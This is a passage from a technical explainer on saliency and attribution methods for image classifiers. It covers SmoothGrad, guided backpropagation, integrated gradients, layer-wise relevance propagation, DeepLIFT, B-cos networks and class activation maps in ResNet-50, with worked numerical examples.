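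Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues explain how depth can cause this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017). In a ReLU network, the gradient is a sum over the routes from input to output on which every ReLU is active, and each route contributes the product of its weights. Two typical inputs each activate half the units in a layer, and a quarter of the units are active for both. Each layer therefore halves the share of routes that the two gradients have in common. With random weights, the correlation between the gradients after $L$ layers is $1/2^L$, so in a deep network they are practically unrelated.

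Skip connections help a lot, because they also carry the gradient around the layers. With batch normalisation as well, the correlation falls only as about $1/\sqrt{L}$, to roughly 0.1 after 100 layers. It should therefore fall less in ResNet-50 than in a plain network of the same depth.

These results hold for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the problem. The results also concern gradients at different inputs, whereas the specks in a map are differences between neighbouring pixels of one image. Shattering therefore makes it plausible, but does not prove, that many specks arise by chance from the exact pixel values of the image.

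A second source of noise is the training run. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and random order of training images, and their accuracies ranged from 87.4% to 89.1%. For each photograph, the researchers divided the size of the average gradient map by the size of the variation around it. The mean ratio was 0.59, and for the deeper ResNet-101 it was 0.44.

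Since the squares of the two sizes add up, a ratio of 0.59 means that about three quarters of the squared size of a single network's map came from chance in training. The starting weights account for only part of this chance variation. When the researchers fixed them and varied the other sources of chance, the ratio rose from this comparison's baseline of 0.69 to 0.83, so most of the variation remained.

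Averaging the maps of many networks reveals a common pattern. The paper's opening illustration averages the maps of 50 networks, and some of the individual maps hardly overlap with the mean. The average does not explain any one network better than that network's own map, because two networks with equal accuracy can compute different functions, and faithful maps of them should then differ. The variation is a problem mainly for people who want to learn about the subject of the pictures, such as which features of a tissue sample predict a disease.

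### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues proposed to remove the small-scale fluctuations by averaging. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image $n$ times and takes the mean of the gradient maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla z_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

They recommend a $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. Judging by eye, they found the maps for 200 random photographs consistently more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients.

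Averaging also changes what the map explains. The mean of the gradients is the gradient of the mean, so with many samples SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a different function,

$$\tilde{z}_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[z_c(x + \varepsilon)\right]$$

which is the average logit over noisy copies of the picture. This can partly correct saturation. In the flat function above, the slope at $x = 1.1$ is zero, but with $\sigma = 0.2$ about 31% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad returns 0.31. At $x = 2$ practically no copies reach the sloping part, and the answer is still zero.

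It also matters whether one takes absolute values before or after averaging. If a slope is +3 for half the samples and −3 for the other half, the signed average is 0, while the average of the absolute values is 3. Only the signed average is the gradient of the averaged logit.

*AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that SmoothGrad's noise pushes some pixel values outside the range an image can have, and puts the share of invalid samples as high as 12.6%. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) finds that input noise shifts the features of an attribution map sideways in convolutional networks that forecast the weather. If image classifiers behave the same way, some of SmoothGrad's smoothness is blur from averaging shifted maps.

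Making the map look smoother also does not make it less dependent on the training run. When Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad on top of integrated gradients, the signal-to-noise ratio on ResNet-18 was 0.68, compared with 0.70 without SmoothGrad.

### Changing the rule at ReLU

Two other methods produce much cleaner pictures by altering the backward pass. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced the deconvolution network, or DeconvNet, to show what the intermediate layers respond to. Simonyan and colleagues proved that it matches ordinary backpropagation except at ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient there wherever the forward input was negative, while DeconvNet ignores the forward input and blocks the gradient wherever the gradient itself is negative.

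Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, needed a method for a network without max pooling, on which DeconvNet worked badly. They combined the two rules into guided backpropagation, which passes a value on only if both the forward input and the arriving gradient are positive. Four units illustrate the difference:

| Forward input | Arriving gradient | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
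|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| −4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both modified rules delete the unit in the second row, which was active and lowered the logit. Applied at every layer, they also delete features that help the class by suppressing evidence against it. Springenberg and colleagues say that neither method computes a true gradient.

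Guided backpropagation can produce images that have nothing to do with the class, even though its crisp outlines of fur, eyes and edges make it look like the best explanation of the three. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved this in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* for a simple network with one convolutional layer of many random filters, a ReLU and a random output layer. For a patch $y$ of the image, guided backpropagation adds up the filters $w$ that were active on it (those with $w \cdot y > 0$), with only positive weights. Random filters point in all directions, but the active ones all lie on the same side as $y$. Their components perpendicular to $y$ cancel, so the sum points along $y$.

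Together, the patches approximately reproduce the photograph, whichever logit one starts from. The sum has the same length for every patch, so faint patches appear as strongly as vivid ones. The plain gradient gives the same filters both positive and negative weights, which cancel and leave noise. Noise is the correct result for a random network, which has learned nothing about the picture.

For trained networks the argument is only approximate. Trained filters respond to patterns such as edges, so patches without them disappear from the map, which becomes a filtered copy of the photograph. Nie and colleagues argue that in VGG-16 the modified gradients of any two units in the first fully connected layer are nearly identical, so how a class combines them hardly affects the map. ResNet-50 has no such layer, so this step does not apply to it directly. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) gives the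 more general explanation that the backward signal can converge to nearly the same pattern for every class, but only when a method modifies the backward rule.

Nie and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed greatly, while the guided and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more favorably, as showing the input information that the network used rather than a score for each input. That could explain why such maps have helped people find spurious cues. But the maps still don't separate the evidence for "panda" from the evidence for "busby", so they are not attributions for a target class.

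### Do steep slopes mark the useful pixels?

The plain gradient at least depends on the class, but it may still be largest at the wrong pixels. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this by ranking the pixels of every image by gradient size. They trained one new network on images that kept only the top-ranked pixels and another on images that kept only the bottom-ranked ones. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate.

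But for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest whenever the images kept less than 40% of their pixels. A random ranking would have produced no difference on average. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test is limited because it measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, and nobody knows which features the original network used.

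They therefore built a dataset in which the useful pixels are known. Each image stacks two blocks, a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless square pattern, in random order. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern changed almost no predictions. Yet the gradients highlighted both blocks. In a version of the dataset where the digit was always on top, they highlighted only the digit.

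The gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images, which Shah and colleagues call feature leakage. They proved that it occurs in a very wide network with one hidden layer, where the gradient can be equally large in every block that might hold the signal and zero in blocks that never hold it.

They conclude that gradients "grossly violate" the assumption behind these maps. That is fair if one reads a map as showing the evidence in this picture, but the gradient may be right as a measure of sensitivity. A network that has to recognise a digit in either block should respond if strokes of a digit begin to appear in the other block.

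### Gradients of robust networks

Adversarially trained networks did much better on all these tests. Adversarial training changes every image within a small limit $\epsilon$ to make the loss $L$ as large as possible, then trains the network on the changed images. The gradients of these networks marked the digit and not the pattern, and on the real datasets the top-ranked pixels were the more useful ones.

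The reason for the cleaner maps is partly arithmetic. If every input number may change by up to $\epsilon$, the worst change moves each one in the direction of its slope, so that

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Adversarial training therefore acts as a penalty on the sum of the absolute slopes. Such penalties tend to push many small values to zero and leave a few large ones. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives this and shows the effect on ResNet-50, whose maps are noisy after ordinary training and sparse after adversarial training. Strictly, the penalty is on the slopes of the loss, so it restrains changes in the differences between logits but not shifts common to all of them.

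Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, add that robust networks respond more to changes that turn a picture into another realistic picture than to changes that make it unrealistic. The networks' gradients therefore lie mostly along realistic changes, which people can recognise. This would explain why the remaining pixels are meaningful, but sparsity alone would not. Srinivas and Bordt also distinguish robustness that matches an ideal classifier's from excessive robustness, so more robustness is not always better.

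*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared nine attribution methods on ordinary and robust versions of five architectures. Gradient-based maps located the object significantly better on the robust networks, while methods based on feature maps or on hiding parts of the image showed no significant difference. But robustness reduced accuracy, from 76.15% to 56.25% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The cleaner map therefore explains a different and much less accurate network, and cannot replace the ordinary network's map.

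## How can the target logit be divided among the pixels?

Gradient maps show which pixels the target logit is sensitive to, but the gradients do not add up to the logit. Several methods are designed to produce attributions that do add up to the logit, or to a change in it, so that each pixel's value is its share of the total.

### Input times gradient

The simplest method borrows from linear models. If $z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the contribution of $x_i$ is its weight times its value. Input times gradient uses the slope as the weight:

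$$R_i^c = x_i\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}$$

As long as the same ReLUs stay active, a ReLU network is exactly linear apart from a constant. Its logit is therefore

$$z_c(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} + r_c(x)$$

where $r_c(x)$ collects the biases, the constants that the layers add, as far as they reach the logit through active units. The attributions add up to the logit minus this remainder.

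Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje give the example of a single unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). At $x = 10.1$ the output is 0.1, but input times gradient assigns 10.1 to $x$ and −10 to the bias. Just below $x = 10$, it assigns 0 to both. A tiny change in $x$ can therefore move its attribution from 0 to about 10 while the output barely changes.

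Input times gradient also fails when the function saturates. For the function from the previous section, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, it gives $2 \times 0 = 0$ at $x = 2$, although the feature accounts for the whole output.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, also uses the slopes between a baseline $x'$ and the image:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

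Here $F$ is the output to explain, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. With a black baseline, the path is a series of pictures in which the image fades in from black. The method averages the slope of $F$ with respect to each pixel over this series, then multiplies the average by the pixel's total change from baseline to image.

In the example, the output has a slope of 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the input's change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

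The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. By the chain rule, $F$ changes along the path at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$, and integrating this rate over the whole path gives the total change.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum. It makes $m$ blends of baseline and image, with $\alpha = 1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$, runs a forward and backward pass on each, averages the gradients and multiplies by $x - x'$. In the example, with five steps, the slopes at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the result is $2 \times 2/5 = 0.8$. With 25 steps it is 0.96, so using five times as many steps cuts the error to a fifth. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports that the error of a related method also shrinks as $1/m$ on synthetic data.

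Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is too far off. This check takes little computation, but it only tests whether the attributions add up correctly, so it can miss errors on individual pixels that cancel out.

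### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method by listing properties that any attribution should have, because they could not find an experiment that separates a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network. Besides completeness and implementation invariance (identical functions receive identical attributions), they ask for:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
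- Dummy: a feature that the function ignores gets zero.
- Linearity: the attributions for $aF_1 + bF_2$ are $a$ times those for $F_1$ plus $b$ times those for $F_2$.
- Symmetry: two features get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the function and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline.

Linearity is useful for contrastive attribution. The map for the "volcano" logit minus the "sandbar" logit is the difference between the two logits' maps, as long as both use the same baseline.

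Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that only methods that integrate gradients along some path have these properties, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. They prove new versions, one of which replaces symmetry with a condition called symmetric monotonicity.

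"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, acknowledges that averaging over several paths can satisfy the same axioms. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path. Shapley values, which average over the possible orders of adding features, give ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective, which seems right. The axioms rule out some bad methods but do not determine a single correct division of the score.

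### Choosing a baseline and a path

The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero wherever the image equals the baseline. A black baseline therefore gives black pixels zero attribution, even if the network recognises a black cat by its colour. With PyTorch's normalised images, a baseline of zeros is grey, so pixels of that grey get zero attribution instead.

The baseline also determines whether the method handles saturation. In the example at $x = 2$, a baseline of 0 gives an attribution of 1, and a baseline of 0.5 gives 0.5. A baseline of 1.5 gives 0 because the whole path lies on the flat part of the function.

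Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero score is not enough, because a tiny adversarial change to a photograph of a microscope can make it score zero for "elephant", and with that image as the baseline, the map would partly show features of the microscope. They mention random noise as an alternative to a black image, though black may give cleaner edges.

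Another method, expected gradients, averages the attributions over many baselines. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) uses it as part of a medical explanation method. The attributions sum to the output for the image minus the mean output for the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows. Suppose a pixel with brightness $x$ adds $wx$ to the logit, and the pixel is black, so $x = 0$. Its attribution is 0 with a black baseline and $-w$ with a white one, so the average of the two is $-w/2$. If darkness supports the class, $w$ is negative and the black pixel gets positive credit. However, this average in effect compares the pixel with mid-grey, so a mid-grey pixel gets no credit.

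The attributions also depend on the path. For $f = x_1 x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the straight-line path gives each feature ½. If $x_1$ moves first and $x_2$ second, $x_1$ gets 0, because the slope of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ is zero while $x_2 = 0$, and $x_2$ gets 1. Both results satisfy completeness.

Sarpong and Commey list three main alternatives to the straight line: paths that adapt to the network's gradients, paths that go from a blurred image to a sharp one, and paths produced by a generative model. The usual reason for using them is that a half-faded photograph is unlike anything in the training data, so its gradients may be a poor guide to how the network treats real pictures. Causal Integrated Gradients instead follows a causal graph of the features. That makes sense for medical records and other tabular data, but the pixels of a photograph have no obvious causal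 graph.

Other variants keep the straight path but divide the logit among parts other than pixels. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) divides a class logit among wavelet coefficients, each of which describes detail at a certain scale and place. The wavelet transform is linear, so a straight line between two sets of coefficients is also a straight line between two images. If the baselines match, the method therefore passes through the same blended images as the pixel version and divides the same total, but it can separate coarse shapes from fine texture.

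*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) attributes logits to groups of pixels. It uses second derivatives to find pixels that affect the logit jointly, merges them into sets with the help of an image segmentation model, and integrates each set's gradient over 50 to 100 steps. Because it takes the absolute value of the gradient at each step, the attributions can sum to more than $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline, although the paper states that this is an upper bound. For $f(x) = -x$ with baseline 0 and input 1, the output changes by −1, but the attribution is +1. The maps may still locate important groups, but they don't divide the logit among them.

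### Must the output be a probability?

Lerma and Lucas argue that integrated gradients can only be applied to probabilities, not logits. Adding the same $g(x)$ to every logit of a network leaves its probabilities unchanged, so if the probabilities are the output, the original and shifted networks are functionally equivalent. Their logit attributions still differ, and the differences sum to $g(x) - g(x')$, so explaining logits would violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues do define $F$ as a function with values between 0 and 1.

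But the axiom applies to whatever function one chooses. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) states it as a requirement that attributions depend only on the function, not on how it is coded. If $F$ is the logit of "greyhound", the two shifted networks compute different functions, so the axiom permits different maps. One Wave To Explain Them All and H-Sets both explain logits and cite the axiom.

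The reply is logically correct, since the axiom doesn't specify which layer counts as the output. But Lerma and Lucas have a point, because someone who cites implementation invariance to show that a map depends only on the network's predictions cannot then use logits. The log-odds are acceptable on either view because they depend only on the probability.

The choice between logit and probability also affects the baseline's score. With 1,000 classes, a black image has a probability close to zero for most classes, so the attributions nearly sum to the predicted probability. A logit has no natural zero, so a user has to report the baseline logit $z_c(x')$ to show what total the map divides.

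### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides the score one layer at a time. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, describe it as a way to decompose a prediction into relevance scores for single pixels. It starts with a relevance of $z_c$ at the target logit and zero at the other logits. Each unit $k$ then passes its relevance $R_k$ back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it:

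$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ in the layer below and $w_{jk}$ is the weight from $j$ to $k$. The fractions for each unit $k$ sum to one, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. If the denominator includes the unit's bias, the bias receives part of the score, and the shares passed to the layer below no longer sum to the total.

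The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit has relevance 5 and two inputs, which contribute 6 and −5.9. The denominator is their sum, 0.1, so the inputs receive 300 and −295. The epsilon rule increases the denominator's absolute value by a small number $\varepsilon$. The gamma rule replaces each weight $w$ with $w + \gamma\max(0, w)$, which strengthens positive contributions.

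| Rule | Denominator | First input | Second input | Total passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.1 | 300 | −295 | 5 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 0.5 | 0.6 | 50 | −49.2 | 0.8 |
| Gamma, with γ = 0.25 | 1.6 | 23.4 | −18.4 | 5 |

The epsilon rule loses relevance, most of all at units where positive and negative contributions cancel. The gamma rule conserves relevance but discounts evidence against the class. With a very large γ, only positive contributions count, and the backward signal can become nearly the same for every class, as with guided backpropagation. In the form given here, the gamma rule assumes that activations are not negative. This is true after a ReLU, but normalised pixels can be negative, so the first layer needs another rule.

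ResNet-50 requires two further steps. The first deals with batch normalisation, which uses fixed constants once training is over. With mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$, scale $s$ and shift $t$, a convolution followed by normalisation computes

$$s\,\frac{w \cdot a - \mu}{\sigma} + t = \Big(\frac{s}{\sigma}\,w\Big)\cdot a + \Big(t - \frac{s\mu}{\sigma}\Big)$$

The right-hand side is a single convolution with new weights and a bias. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) recommends merging the two layers this way before applying LRP. Merging them leaves the network's function unchanged but can change the map. For example, a negative $s$ reverses the sign of every weight, so the gamma rule strengthens the wrong contributions unless it is applied to the merged weights. Older networks used normalisation layers that divide by a quantity computed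 from the image itself. These layers are not linear, so Binder and colleagues had to derive a separate rule for them.

The second step handles the residual additions, $y = F(u) + u$. Backpropagation copies the gradient into both branches, but copying relevance would double the total at each of the sixteen blocks, multiplying it by 65,536 by the first layer. Relevance must be split instead, and the basic rule gives $R\,u/y$ to the skip connection and $R\,F(u)/y$ to the convolutions. If $u = 3$, $F(u) = -1$ and $R = 4$, the skip connection receives 6 and the convolutions receive −2. When the branches nearly cancel, these shares become very large, as they do inside a layer.

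*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) introduces a propagation rule for residual connections. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) found that the map showed artifacts unless the contributions from the two branches were put on the same scale before being added.

In ResNet-50's last layers, each cell $A^k_{ij}$ of the final feature maps receives $w_k^c A^k_{ij}/49$, and these values add up to the logit minus the last layer's bias. In the layers below, the division depends on the chosen rules, so a paper that reports "LRP on ResNet-50" should name the rule for each layer.

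LRP starts from the logit, so adding the same amount to every class's logit changes the relevance it assigns, even though the softmax probabilities stay the same. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) built two final layers for the same network that gave identical probabilities. They placed photographs of different classes in a grid and measured the share of positive relevance that fell on the photograph of the target class. It was 65.7% with one layer and 11.9% with the other.

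### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also works backwards through the layers, but it divides differences from a reference. It runs the network on the image and on a reference input, which plays the role of the baseline, and records how much every unit's activation differs between the two runs. For a unit with input $u$ and output $v$, the multiplier is

$$m = \frac{\Delta v}{\Delta u}$$

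where $\Delta$ stands for the difference from the reference. This is the Rescale rule for ReLUs and similar functions. For convolutions, the multipliers are the weights. They combine across layers as derivatives do in the chain rule, and multiplying the result by $\Delta x_i$ gives the attribution. The attributions add up to the change in the target output.

In $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with $x = 2$ and a reference of 0, the input to the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT divides the change in output by the change in input to get a multiplier of $-1/{-2} = ½$. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the attribution is $½ \times 2 = 1$. Integrated gradients gives the same result, but DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass. In the example with a bias of −10, DeepLIFT gives $x = 10.1$ an attribution of 0.1, and the attribution does not jump at 10.

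*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule is equivalent to applying integrated gradients separately at each layer. The rule can still give different attributions from integrated gradients applied to the whole network, because a straight path between two images usually bends after passing through a ReLU, while DeepLIFT treats each layer's inputs as if they had moved in a straight line.

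As a result, DeepLIFT can give different attributions for the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

Their outputs agree for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 1 and the attributions are:

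| Method | $f$: $x_1$, $x_2$ | $g$: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, biases left out of the denominators | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

The example counts against DeepLIFT and LRP if an attribution should describe only what the network computes from its input. It is a weaker objection for someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its score, because $f$ and $g$ subtract the 1 at different points.

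### When the methods agree

In ReLU networks without biases, all four methods give the same map if the baseline is zero. Multiplying the input to such a network by a positive number multiplies every activation and the output by the same number, and leaves the same ReLUs active. The gradient is therefore constant along the path from zero to the image, so integrated gradients reduces to input times gradient. In DeepLIFT, every reference activation is zero, so the multiplier of a ReLU equals its gradient, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is not.

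The basic LRP rule gives each pixel a relevance equal to its value times the gradient of the target logit with respect to it. The relevance of the target logit is its activation times its gradient. If the same is true of every unit in a layer, each active unit's activation cancels the denominator of the rule, and unit $j$ in the layer below receives $R_j = a_j \sum_k w_{jk}\,\partial z_c/\partial a_k$, summed over the active units $k$. This is again activation times gradient, so the argument repeats down to the pixels. It also holds with biases if the denominators include them, and Shrikumar and colleagues note the equivalence for the original LRP rules, up to a scaling factor. The epsilon rule gives nearly the same result when ε is small, but the gamma rule does not.

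ResNet-50 has biases from batch normalisation, so its integrated-gradients and DeepLIFT maps generally differ from its input-times-gradient maps. Merging batch normalisation into the convolutions moves these biases but does not remove them.

### Shifting the input encoding

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues tested how much attributions depend on how pixel values are coded. They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with black coded as 0 and white as 1. They then made a second network for images coded from −1 to 0 by copying the first network and changing only the first layer's biases, so that $b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m$, where $m$ is the shift in pixel values. Every activation stayed the same, and both networks had an accuracy of 98.3%.

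The plain gradient and guided backpropagation maps were identical for the two encodings, but the maps from input times gradient, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero changed. Input times gradient multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so pixels with value 0 get no attribution. These are the black background in the first encoding and the white strokes in the second, where the background gets all the attribution.

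Integrated gradients with a black baseline gave the same map for both networks. Kindermans and colleagues set this baseline to the smallest pixel value in the data, which moved from 0 to −1 along with the images. They then made this method fail by adding a checkerboard to every image and again adjusting the biases. The smallest value no longer matched the original black at each position, so the checkerboard appeared in the attributions. They made a hand-drawn cat appear with another shift.

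The reply is that anyone who changes the encoding must change the baseline in the same way. If both the image and the baseline shift by $m$, then $(x + m) - (x' + m) = x - x'$. The gradients also stay the same, so the map does too, even when $m$ is an image of a checkerboard or a cat. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* lists this as an axiom called affine scale invariance, which covers stretching as well as shifting.

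This answers the objection for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, where the user sets the baseline. The baseline should be a picture, such as a black image, encoded like any other input. The objection still applies to input times gradient and basic LRP, whose formulas fix the baseline at zero. With PyTorch's ResNet-50, input times gradient compares the photograph with average grey. If a programmer moves the normalisation step inside the network, so that the network accepts pixel values from 0 to 1, the same code compares the photograph with black.

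### B-cos networks

Another approach is to change the network so that its computation is easier to divide up. *B-cos Networks* (2022) proposed this. Böhle, Singh and colleagues added normalisation and attention layers and ran much broader tests in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023). A B-cos network replaces each weighted sum $w \cdot x$ with

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\;\hat w \cdot x$$

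where $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length one, $\cos(x, w)$ is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, and $B$ is usually 2. Take the input (3, 4), which has length 5. With weights (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. With weights (1, 0), the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is only 1.8. A unit can reach its maximum only if its weights line up with its input, and training therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in images of the class.

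For a given image, the cosine factor is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives $W(x)$, and the logits are exactly

$$z(x) = W(x)\,x$$

The attribution map for class $c$ is the element-by-element product of row $c$ of $W(x)$ and the input. Its entries sum exactly to the class logit because the network has no biases. Böhle and colleagues train with binary cross-entropy, so they convert the logit to a probability by dividing it by a constant, adding a fixed number and applying the sigmoid. They also encode each pixel as six numbers, $r, g, b, 1-r, 1-g, 1-b$, because a black pixel in the usual RGB encoding is all zeros and could never contribute to the logit.

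Contributions that sum exactly to the logit can still explain it poorly. Ordinary ReLU networks without biases can also be written as $W(x)\,x$, but, as *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out, their weights do not generally line up with the input in a meaningful way. A pixel's exact share also does not equal the effect of removing that pixel, because $W(x)$ changes with the image. In the example with weights (0.6, 0.8), the first input contributes $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ of the output of 5. Setting that input to zero reduces the cosine to 0.8 and the output to 2.56, a drop of 2.44.

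In *B-cosification* (2024), Arya, Rao and colleagues converted ordinary networks into B-cos networks by setting $B$ to 2, deleting the biases and training further. With ResNet-18, deleting the biases raised the share of positive attribution that fell on the correct photograph in a grid from 47.2% to 87.6%, with almost no change in accuracy.

Some networks learned to compensate for the missing biases. Böhle and colleagues saw maps in which the edges of the picture contributed positively to every class, while the object contributed negatively to the wrong classes. These maps were correct but hard to read, and subtracting the average map of all classes made them clear again. Böhle and colleagues fixed the cause by changing the training targets, so that training pushed the network less towards strongly negative logits.

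The cost in ImageNet accuracy depends on the architecture and the training:

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 90 passes over the data | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-50, 600 passes | 80.9% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, converted from the V1 weights | 76.1% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, converted from the V2 weights | 80.9% | 77.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, 600 passes | 82.5% | 77.5% |

The loss in accuracy is close to zero for the older ResNet-50 recipe and larger for networks with carefully tuned training. Böhle and colleagues expect similar tuning to help B-cos networks, but this has not yet been shown for ConvNeXt. Converting the V2 weights takes little compute but lowers accuracy by 3.6 points.

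Accuracy alone can mislead in medical imaging. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025), Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The B-cos version was less accurate than the ordinary network (80.5% against 83.5%), but it found more of the pneumonia cases (74.8% against 50.6%). Changing the ordinary network's decision threshold might have produced part of that gain.

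The B-cos maps of the X-rays also showed a grid pattern. The pattern comes from convolutions that move two pixels at a time, skipping positions, and it is a real part of how the network computes its score. Smoothing the maps would have hidden the pattern without changing that computation. Arya and colleagues removed the grid by changing the network to filter out fine detail before skipping positions. The average overlap between the maps and the boxes around the pneumonia rose from 4.7% to about 10%, while accuracy fell by roughly another percentage point.

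## How do class activation maps work in a ResNet-50?

Methods that divide a logit among the pixels have to work back through about fifty layers, where most of their problems arise. Class activation maps stop at the 2,048 final feature maps instead. Only an average and a weighted sum lie between these feature maps and the logit, so the division is exact. But the resulting class activation map has only 49 cells, compared with 50,176 pixels in the image.

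### The original method

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the method. In ResNet-50, the logit of class $c$ is the constant $b_c$ plus the means of the final feature maps $A^k$, each multiplied by its weight $w_k^c$. The order of averaging and adding doesn't matter, so we can combine the feature maps first and average over the cells afterwards:

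$$z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

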